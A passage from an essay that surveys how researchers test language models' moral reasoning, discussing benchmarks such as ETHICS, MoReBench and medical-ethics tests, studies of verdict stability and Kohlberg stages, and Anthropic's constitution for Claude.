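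A better defence is that advice can be useful without proving that its verdict is true. Someone wondering whether to tell a friend that her husband is having an affair may want to know what she has overlooked, how the friend might feel later, or how to begin the conversation. She can recognise a relevant consideration when she reads it, much as the committee could follow Ruth's point about the unavoidable deaths without trusting her moral judgement. Terwiesch adds that she could ask a chatbot for several perspectives and get them immediately, at any hour, on subjects she would be embarrassed to raise with another person. On this view, a rating of usefulness measures roughly what it should, and GPT-4 was already about as useful as a distinguished columnist in 2023.

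Some people do want a verdict, however. In four of the twenty dilemmas in the main experiment, people who had read the AI's advice were less likely to choose the AI than people who had not yet read any advice. One was about moving someone's unattended things on a beach, and another was about paying to enter a Confederate historical site. Meincke and colleagues noticed that in these cases Appiah had said plainly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract.

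## What do tests of AI moral reasoning measure?

Many researchers test language models on moral questions by scoring the answers against criteria they set themselves, rather than by asking people which advice they prefer. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested models' ethical competence. All but one asked models for moral verdicts. Three-quarters compared those verdicts with a reference, such as the judgements of experts or of people recruited online, and 41% checked whether models were consistent across similar cases or repeated questions. Only 39% assessed the quality of the reasoning.

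What a high score could show depends on what the researchers count as a good answer.

| A good answer | A high score could show | It leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matches certain people's verdicts | That the model can predict what those people think | Whether they are right |
| Follows a profession's rules | Knowledge of established standards | Whether the standards are right |
| Contains the points on an expert's list | Expertise in ethical theory | Whether the model gives each point its proper weight |
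| Stays the same when only irrelevant details change | That the model avoids one source of error | How often its stable answers are right |
| Reaches an acceptable verdict for good reasons | Expertise in moral verdicts, if the testers know which verdicts and reasons are good | Whether they do know |

The first two kinds of test could also be evidence of expertise in moral verdicts, but only if we had reason to trust the people or rules that supplied the answers.

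### Copying people's verdicts

MedEthEx, one of the first attempts to automate moral expertise, was a program for advising doctors. A single professional medical ethicist trained it on cases such as a patient's refusal of treatment. As Schuster and Kilov explain, she rated how strongly four duties (respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just) bore on each possible response, and then said which response was right. The program looked for a rule that fit all her verdicts and used it to predict what she would say about new cases.

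If Ruth had trained MedEthEx, it would have learned that a competent patient's refusal outweighs a longer life. Her equally knowledgeable colleague could have trained a second copy to conclude the opposite, and each copy might have matched its trainer's judgments perfectly. A single copy couldn't have learned from both, because the program needed one right answer for every case.

Delphi, a later system, learned instead from large numbers of ordinary people's judgements about fairly uncontroversial situations. Someone could type "lying to a friend" and get a short verdict such as "it's wrong". Its training data included the ETHICS dataset, which also became a common benchmark (a standard set of test questions). A model does well on ETHICS when its answers agree with the labels people gave.

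A machine can sometimes be more accurate than the people who labelled its training data. Schuster and Kilov give the example of a facial recognition system that, after training on many clear photographs of Barack Obama, can recognise him in one too blurred for most people. We can trust the result because someone knows who is in the photograph and can check. The same system may fail to recognise Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, even in a clear photograph if few people labelled his pictures correctly. Without an independent check, we can't tell whether a hard moral question is like the blurred photograph of Obama, where what the system learned from easy cases still applies, or like the photograph of Rudd, where too few of the labels it learned from were correct.

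High scores on these tests also did not mean that a model's verdicts were stable. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) describes how Albrecht et al. (2022) reversed the verdicts of models with "superhuman" scores on ethics datasets by rewording the questions without changing anything morally important. Similarly, Delphi rated genocide as wrong, but as "okay" if it created jobs.

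As with the order effects in philosophers, a reversal reveals an error even if nobody knows the right answer. Suppose a model changes its answer to 30% of yes-or-no questions when someone rewords them. For each of those questions, exactly one of its two answers is right. So across both wordings the model can't be right more than 85% of the time, even if it scored 99% on the original questions.

Researchers have since replaced or extended each of these methods. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, note that models score near the maximum on older benchmarks of moral values and may have seen the questions during training. Some newer tests therefore keep the spread of human opinion instead of a single label. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, used 1,618 real dilemmas from an online forum, each with about 32 human judgements.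 They asked each model the same question as many times as people had answered it, and compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts. Models came close to the human share when people largely agreed. When people split almost evenly, GPT models' shares differed from the human shares by about 34 percentage points on average.

This shows that models are poor at reproducing disagreement, which matters if we use them to estimate how opinion divides. Their verdicts could still be good. If people split 50 to 50 on whether an act is acceptable, a model that gave the right answer every time it was asked would differ from the human share by 50 points, the largest gap possible for that question.

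Researchers now routinely check whether rewording a case changes a model's answer, and about two-thirds of the papers in Snoswell and colleagues' survey considered the effect of presentation. The problem that Albrecht et al. found persists, however. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites a study by Shaw et al. from the same year, in which incidental emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

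### Testing models on medical ethics

A hospital that wanted something like MedEthEx today would probably give a general-purpose language model a professional code to follow. This would avoid tying the advice to one ethicist's verdicts, but someone would still have to choose the code. *MedConstBench* (2026) tests this approach by giving ten models 400 clinical dilemmas, both with no code and with each of three sets of principles, including ones labelled AMA and WHO. It uses the same ten models as judges.

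Other tests grade models against one country's rules. For *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation* (2026), researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai turned 168 articles of Chinese regulations on reproductive ethics into 986 questions, most of them open-ended. They gave the questions to eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.7, and scored each open-ended answer on whether it complied with the rules, gave safe guidance, identified the problem, cited sources, made useful suggestions and showed empathy. All the models were poor at citing the rules and expressing empathy, and the researchers concluded that models were too unreliable to counsel patients without supervision.

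That warning is sensible for a Chinese clinic, because a patient who gets confident advice that breaks the regulations could lose time, money or legal protection. But the test measures knowledge of established standards, as a consultant's certification exam does. If a regulation unjustly denied a woman treatment, a model would score lower on compliance for answering that she should have it. *PsychEthicsBench* (2026) tests models against Australian guidelines on mental health care. Where another country's rules conflict with those guidelines, no single answer could satisfy both.

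### Marking the reasoning

If a test scores only verdicts, a model can pass it by guessing or by remembering the answers. MoReBench, which appeared in 2025, is an attempt to score the reasoning instead. Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) introduce the benchmark and contrast it with traditional ones, which often focus on outcomes in fields with objectively correct answers.

As Zhu and Lazar describe it, MoReBench has 1,000 moral dilemmas, half of them public. For each dilemma, professional philosophers wrote a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria for judging an answer, weighted by importance. Some criteria concern which considerations the answer identifies, and others concern whether its reasoning is clear and logical, whether it helps the person decide, and whether it avoids harmful advice. Some have negative weights, so an answer loses points for meeting them. A model writes an analysis of the dilemma,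 and another AI system judges whether the analysis meets each criterion. The score is calculated from these judgments and the weights.

A much shorter, invented rubric for the man with gangrene might look like this:

| The answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Says that a competent adult may refuse treatment | 3 |
| Asks whether the man understands what refusing will mean | 3 |
| Considers how much longer he might live after an amputation | 2 |
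| Takes account of what his wife and son say | 1 |
| Suggests tricking him into consenting | −3 |

Suppose an answer's score is the percentage of the nine available points it earns. Ruth's colleague gets 100% for a page that covers the first four criteria and concludes that the surgeon should operate. Daniel writes, "Don't operate. He knows what he's turning down." His verdict is right, but he earns only the three points for the second criterion and scores 33%. The philosopher who wrote the rubric could deduct points for recommending the operation, but she would then be judging the colleague's verdict by her own. MoReBench's criteria about harmful advice penalize some verdicts in this way, so it isn't wholly neutral about them. But two answers that recommend different actions can both score well.

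Chiu et al. (2026) report in *MoReBench* that a model's size and its performance in mathematics, coding and science did not predict how well it reasoned about morality. A separate set of 150 examples tested whether models could reason within five major ethical theories, a very pure form of expertise in ethical theory. Models favoured some theories, particularly Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, over others. Chiu et al. suggest that common training methods may have caused this.

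Even the best models seemed to miss a lot on the main test, in which Zhu and Lazar scored thirteen models' open-ended answers against the philosophers' rubrics. Scores ranged from 63% to 75% and averaged 71%.

### Asking models to write the rubrics

Zhu and Lazar think these scores make models look worse than they are. The philosophers wrote rubrics listing everything a good analysis should mention, but the models were asked to write an analysis, and a good one leaves things out. So Zhu and Lazar asked models to write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas, using MoReBench's own instructions, and had the benchmark's AI judge check whether each of the philosophers' points appeared.

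When writing rubrics, three leading models captured 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' points, counted by weight. Their earlier open answers to the same cases scored only 68% to 72%. Four much smaller models wrote rubrics nearly as well, capturing 81% to 86%, although their open answers scored only 53% to 58%.

In 100 cases chosen to favour the philosophers, each of eleven models also listed, on average, about five points per case that the philosophers had left out, and missed about two that the philosophers had included. The models and the philosophers were almost level on points about consequences, harm and benefit. Nearly half of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or presenting the dilemma in a balanced way. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some people wouldn't count such advice as a moral consideration.

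Zhu and Lazar also found fault with the philosophers' rubrics. Under MoReBench's instructions, each criterion should describe something most good answers would include, and shouldn't depend on one line of argument. They judged that 44% of the 11,450 criteria broke this rule. Some philosophers had packed several demands into one criterion, or required the answer to make its point in a particular way. Rewriting the faulty criteria raised the average score from 70.9% to 89.3%.

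This seriously challenges the pessimistic reading of MoReBench. If a philosopher's criterion demands that a solution be both "suitable and humane", a model that discusses only whether it is humane gets no credit, the same as a model that says nothing relevant. Nobody asked philosophers to write open answers for the judge to mark either, so, as Zhu and Lazar point out, we can't tell whether a score of 60% is better or worse than a human expert would get. Ruth, for example, might well score 65%.

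The higher scores also call for caution, because looser criteria are easier to meet and scores would have risen whether or not the original criteria were unfair. Under the rewritten criteria, Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0%, compared with 90.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Small models may have almost as much knowledge of moral considerations as large ones, or the revised test may be too easy to distinguish good reasoning from mediocre reasoning.

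Almost every step also relied on an AI judge. GPT-5.4 wrote rubrics, helped to decide which points were unique to the models or to the philosophers, and picked out the philosophers' faulty criteria. It also scored best in the comparison of unique points that it had helped to judge. Zhu and Lazar took precautions, such as having Gemini 3.1 Pro review the rewritten criteria. They chose GPT-5.4 to look for faults because it was the strictest of three possible judges, all of which ranked the philosophers' rubrics last. But AI judges may share a bias toward the tidy, general criteria that AI systems write. A useful check would be to give the judge a rubric written for a different dilemma and count how many of the philosophers' points it still marked as present. Philosophers could also mark a sample without knowing who had written what.

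### Listing and weighing

Despite these doubts, the results are good evidence that models have a large part of expertise in ethical theory. Much of what Ruth gained from her training is the ability to say which considerations bear on a case, including those that count against her own view. According to the AI judge, the models in this study did this about as thoroughly as the philosophers.

After listing the relevant considerations, one must still decide how much each should count. For the man with gangrene, Ruth and her colleague would write nearly the same list, including his authority over his own body, the years he might gain, his family's wishes and the chance that he would adapt to losing a leg. Both would get full marks on a test of their lists, yet they disagree about the case. Ruth thinks his authority over his own body settles the matter if he is competent, while her colleague thinks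 the years he might gain can outweigh it.

MoReBench's weights don't remove this difficulty. They set how many points an answer earns for including something, and an answer may need to include a consideration that shouldn't decide the case. For example, any good answer about this man should discuss the years of life he would lose, even if other considerations outweigh them.

Zhu and Lazar claim that models can weigh moral considerations. They distinguish four abilities: identifying the relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing those considerations, and recommending an action that fits the weighing. They think the rubrics that models wrote are evidence of the first two, and that the improved scores are evidence of the third and, in part, the fourth. But they admit that their method doesn't test whether a recommendation follows from the argument for it.

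The improved scores are weaker evidence of weighing considerations than they seem. Zhu and Lazar say that the philosophers' criteria sometimes required an answer both to identify a consideration and to explain how it affected the overall reasoning. Suppose someone made the criterion "Explains why the man's refusal outweighs his wife's wishes" more general by changing it to "Considers the man's refusal". More answers would pass, but the criterion would no longer test weighing. Keeping the original isn't ideal either, because it assumes the philosopher's view that the refusal should prevail.

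An optimist can reply that this standard is too high for any test. Snoswell and colleagues argue that reasonable people disagree on most complicated moral problems, so testers should stop looking for a single correct answer. They would check whether a model's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, whether it can justify them, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are understandable. We judge our colleagues by roughly these standards, and a model that met them would be a better adviser than many people.

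Only 15% of the papers in their survey tested whether verdicts were reasonable, so many more studies could try this. But a reasonable verdict can be false. Ruth's colleague is reasonable, yet he would have the surgeon amputate a competent patient's leg by force. If the testers judge his verdict to be outside the acceptable range, they are relying on their own moral verdict.

Galatolo and colleagues want an AI system to help people think for themselves, and they argue that such an assistant doesn't have to be sure what is right. Their benchmark, AMAeval, tests whether a model can work out what a general value, such as fairness, requires in a particular situation and then judge whether each possible action is likely to meet that requirement. The open models they tested varied widely in performance and had persistent trouble with abductive reasoning, which generally means working back from what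 we observe to the best explanation of it. Their assistant would do much the same job as Mintz-Woo's philosopher and, like that philosopher, would need only expertise in ethical theory.

### When nobody points out what matters

Someone who writes down a dilemma has usually already picked out some of the relevant facts for the reader. If the surgeon asks whether he may operate on a competent man who refuses, he has already selected competence and refusal from everything he saw on the ward. Daniel has to notice by himself that the man started refusing only after a bad night.

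Kilov and colleagues designed their study to test whether models can notice such things. They divided moral competence into five parts: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, judging how important each is, giving reasons why they matter, combining those reasons into a verdict, and recognising what further information is needed. Six models answered questions on all five: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3.

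The first experiment used twelve cases from existing research. In one, a man called Heinz can't afford the only drug that might save his dying wife. The researchers also collected answers from 22 laypeople and chose the best one for each case. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers on each of the five parts. No model did significantly worse than the laypeople on any part. Four did significantly better at identifying the relevant features, and three at weighing them.

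The second experiment used twelve unpublished scenarios, which the models couldn't have seen in training. The researchers removed morally loaded words and included morally irrelevant details. This time, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek were significantly worse than laypeople at identifying what mattered, and Claude and Gemini were also worse at weighing it. We calculate from the published estimates that raters would prefer Claude's list of relevant features to a layperson's about 41% of the time, down from about 53% in the first experiment.

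The models still gave reasons and reached conclusions about as well as laypeople did, and Gemini was better than laypeople at identifying what further information was needed. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 were not significantly worse than laypeople on any part. The experiment therefore shows that some models, but not necessarily all, struggled when the case had not been simplified for them.

It is also hard to say exactly what caused the change, because the second set of scenarios was new as well as messier, and most of its raters were British, whereas most in the first experiment were North American. To isolate the effect of irrelevant details, researchers would need to give the same models two versions of each new scenario, one with the details and one without. Kilov and colleagues published the study in conference proceedings in July 2026, but they tested models that developers have since replaced,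 so the results can't show how well current models would do.

The second experiment also included professional philosophers, whose answers were no better than laypeople's on any of the five parts, though the researchers had expected them to be. This could mean that training in philosophy doesn't help people see what matters in a messy situation, which would fit the doubts about Ruth's first committee meeting. But only twelve philosophers took part, and the researchers used answers from nine. They had also picked the best of several lay answers for each case, which makes laypeople look better than they are on average. The raters were members of the public, so like the people who rated Appiah's advice, they could reward an answer for seeming good.

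Seth Lazar co-wrote both this study and the more optimistic one with Zhu. The two studies are compatible, because a model can know which considerations matter in general and still overlook one in a story with many details. Zhu and Lazar say that a model might write excellent rubrics and still fail in messier situations.

### When the reasons and the choice don't match

Some researchers suspect that models have learned to sound moral. Several of their studies use the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment (stage 1) through respect for law and order (stage 4) to universal principles (stage 6).

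In an early example, *Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* (2024), Rashid, Skelly and colleagues gave two versions of ChatGPT a test that asks people to rate arguments for and against an action. People score well if they rate arguments by their quality, even when the arguments support the side they reject. GPT-4 averaged 29 out of 100 and GPT-3.5 averaged 19, both "medium" on the test's scale. The test measures fairness towards arguments, which an expert in ethical theory ought to have, but a person could score 100 and still reach the wrong verdict on both of the test's cases.

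Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including Heinz's, and had AI judges assign each answer to one of Kohlberg's stages. The judges put 86% of the answers in the top two stages, where only about 20% of adults' answers usually fall. Even the smallest model's answers were almost all in those stages. Some models argued from high principles but chose actions that the researchers considered more typical of stages 3 and 4. This mismatch was greatest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in the largest models trained specifically to reason.

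Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". They hypothesize that training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally produces it. They also report that most models' actions were broadly aligned with their reasons.

Assigning a stage to an action is a problem because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons. Heinz might steal the drug because a life matters more than property, or because he would be lonely without his wife, and he does the same thing either way. The test that Rashid and colleagues used has an argument on each side of the question for each of the six stages. So a model that cites a universal principle and then advises Heinz not to steal hasn't necessarily contradicted itself. A model also doesn't have to develop as a child does to reason well.

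A clearer sign of trouble would be an answer that combined the principle that a competent refusal is always binding with a recommendation that the surgeon operate on a clearly competent man who had refused. The reasons and the verdict couldn't both be right, and this would be clear without Kohlberg's theory. Testing for such contradictions would be worthwhile because people who read a model's advice assume that its reasons explain its recommendation. None of the 69 papers in Snoswell and colleagues' survey checked whether models' justifications were the real basis for their verdicts.

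### Right answers for the right reasons

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) call for tests of moral competence, which they define as producing morally appropriate outputs on the basis of morally relevant considerations. They distinguish this from moral performance, which requires only that the outputs be morally appropriate. They wrote that competence is "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale" (quoted by UAB, an American university).

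The distinction is similar to Cholbi's requirement that an expert's right answers be no accident. If a model tells the surgeon not to operate because the man is competent and has refused, it should also give good advice about the next patient. But if it gives that answer because the patient is in the right in most of the stories it learned from, it might give the same advice about a delirious man who is pulling out his drip. The surgeon can't tell from one good answer which kind of model this is.

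Haas and colleagues call for both adversarial tests, which are designed to make the model fail, and confirmatory ones. In the hospital case, testers could change the man's name, his occupation or the day of the week, none of which should affect the advice. They could then change the case so that he is confused or has a contagious disease, either of which might affect it. Advice that changed only when it should would be much better evidence than a high score on a fixed set of questions.

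This is arguably a stricter standard than we apply to people. Nobody has shown what Daniel's verdicts rest on, and the order in which philosophers read two cases affects what they say about them. But we know much more about how people usually go wrong than about how models do. A model may also advise far more people than Daniel could, so a hidden flaw would do more damage. The more serious limitation is that the testers have to decide which outputs are appropriate and which considerations are relevant. If they thought a patient's age was a good reason to ignore his refusal, they would mark a model down for respecting the refusal.

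Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it is "less interested in Claude's ethical theorizing" than in Claude "knowing how to actually be ethical in a specific context". The blogger thezvi quotes this passage, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, from the company's new "constitution" for Claude, a document that sets out how Claude should behave. The constitution also says that many people who know little moral theory still handle real situations wisely. Nolan (2026) reported on the document on 21 January 2026, in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*. Anthropic wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent".

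Anthropic would rather Claude resemble Daniel than Ruth. This is an aim, and it doesn't show that Claude has Daniel's ability. Claude's score on MoReBench doesn't show this either, because it mostly reflects the theorising that interests Anthropic less. The constitution describes the agent Anthropic hopes for as one that people from many ethical traditions would recognise as sensible and open-minded. Testers could ask such people to judge what Claude does, but they would be collecting ratings again, and even people from many traditions can share a prejudice.
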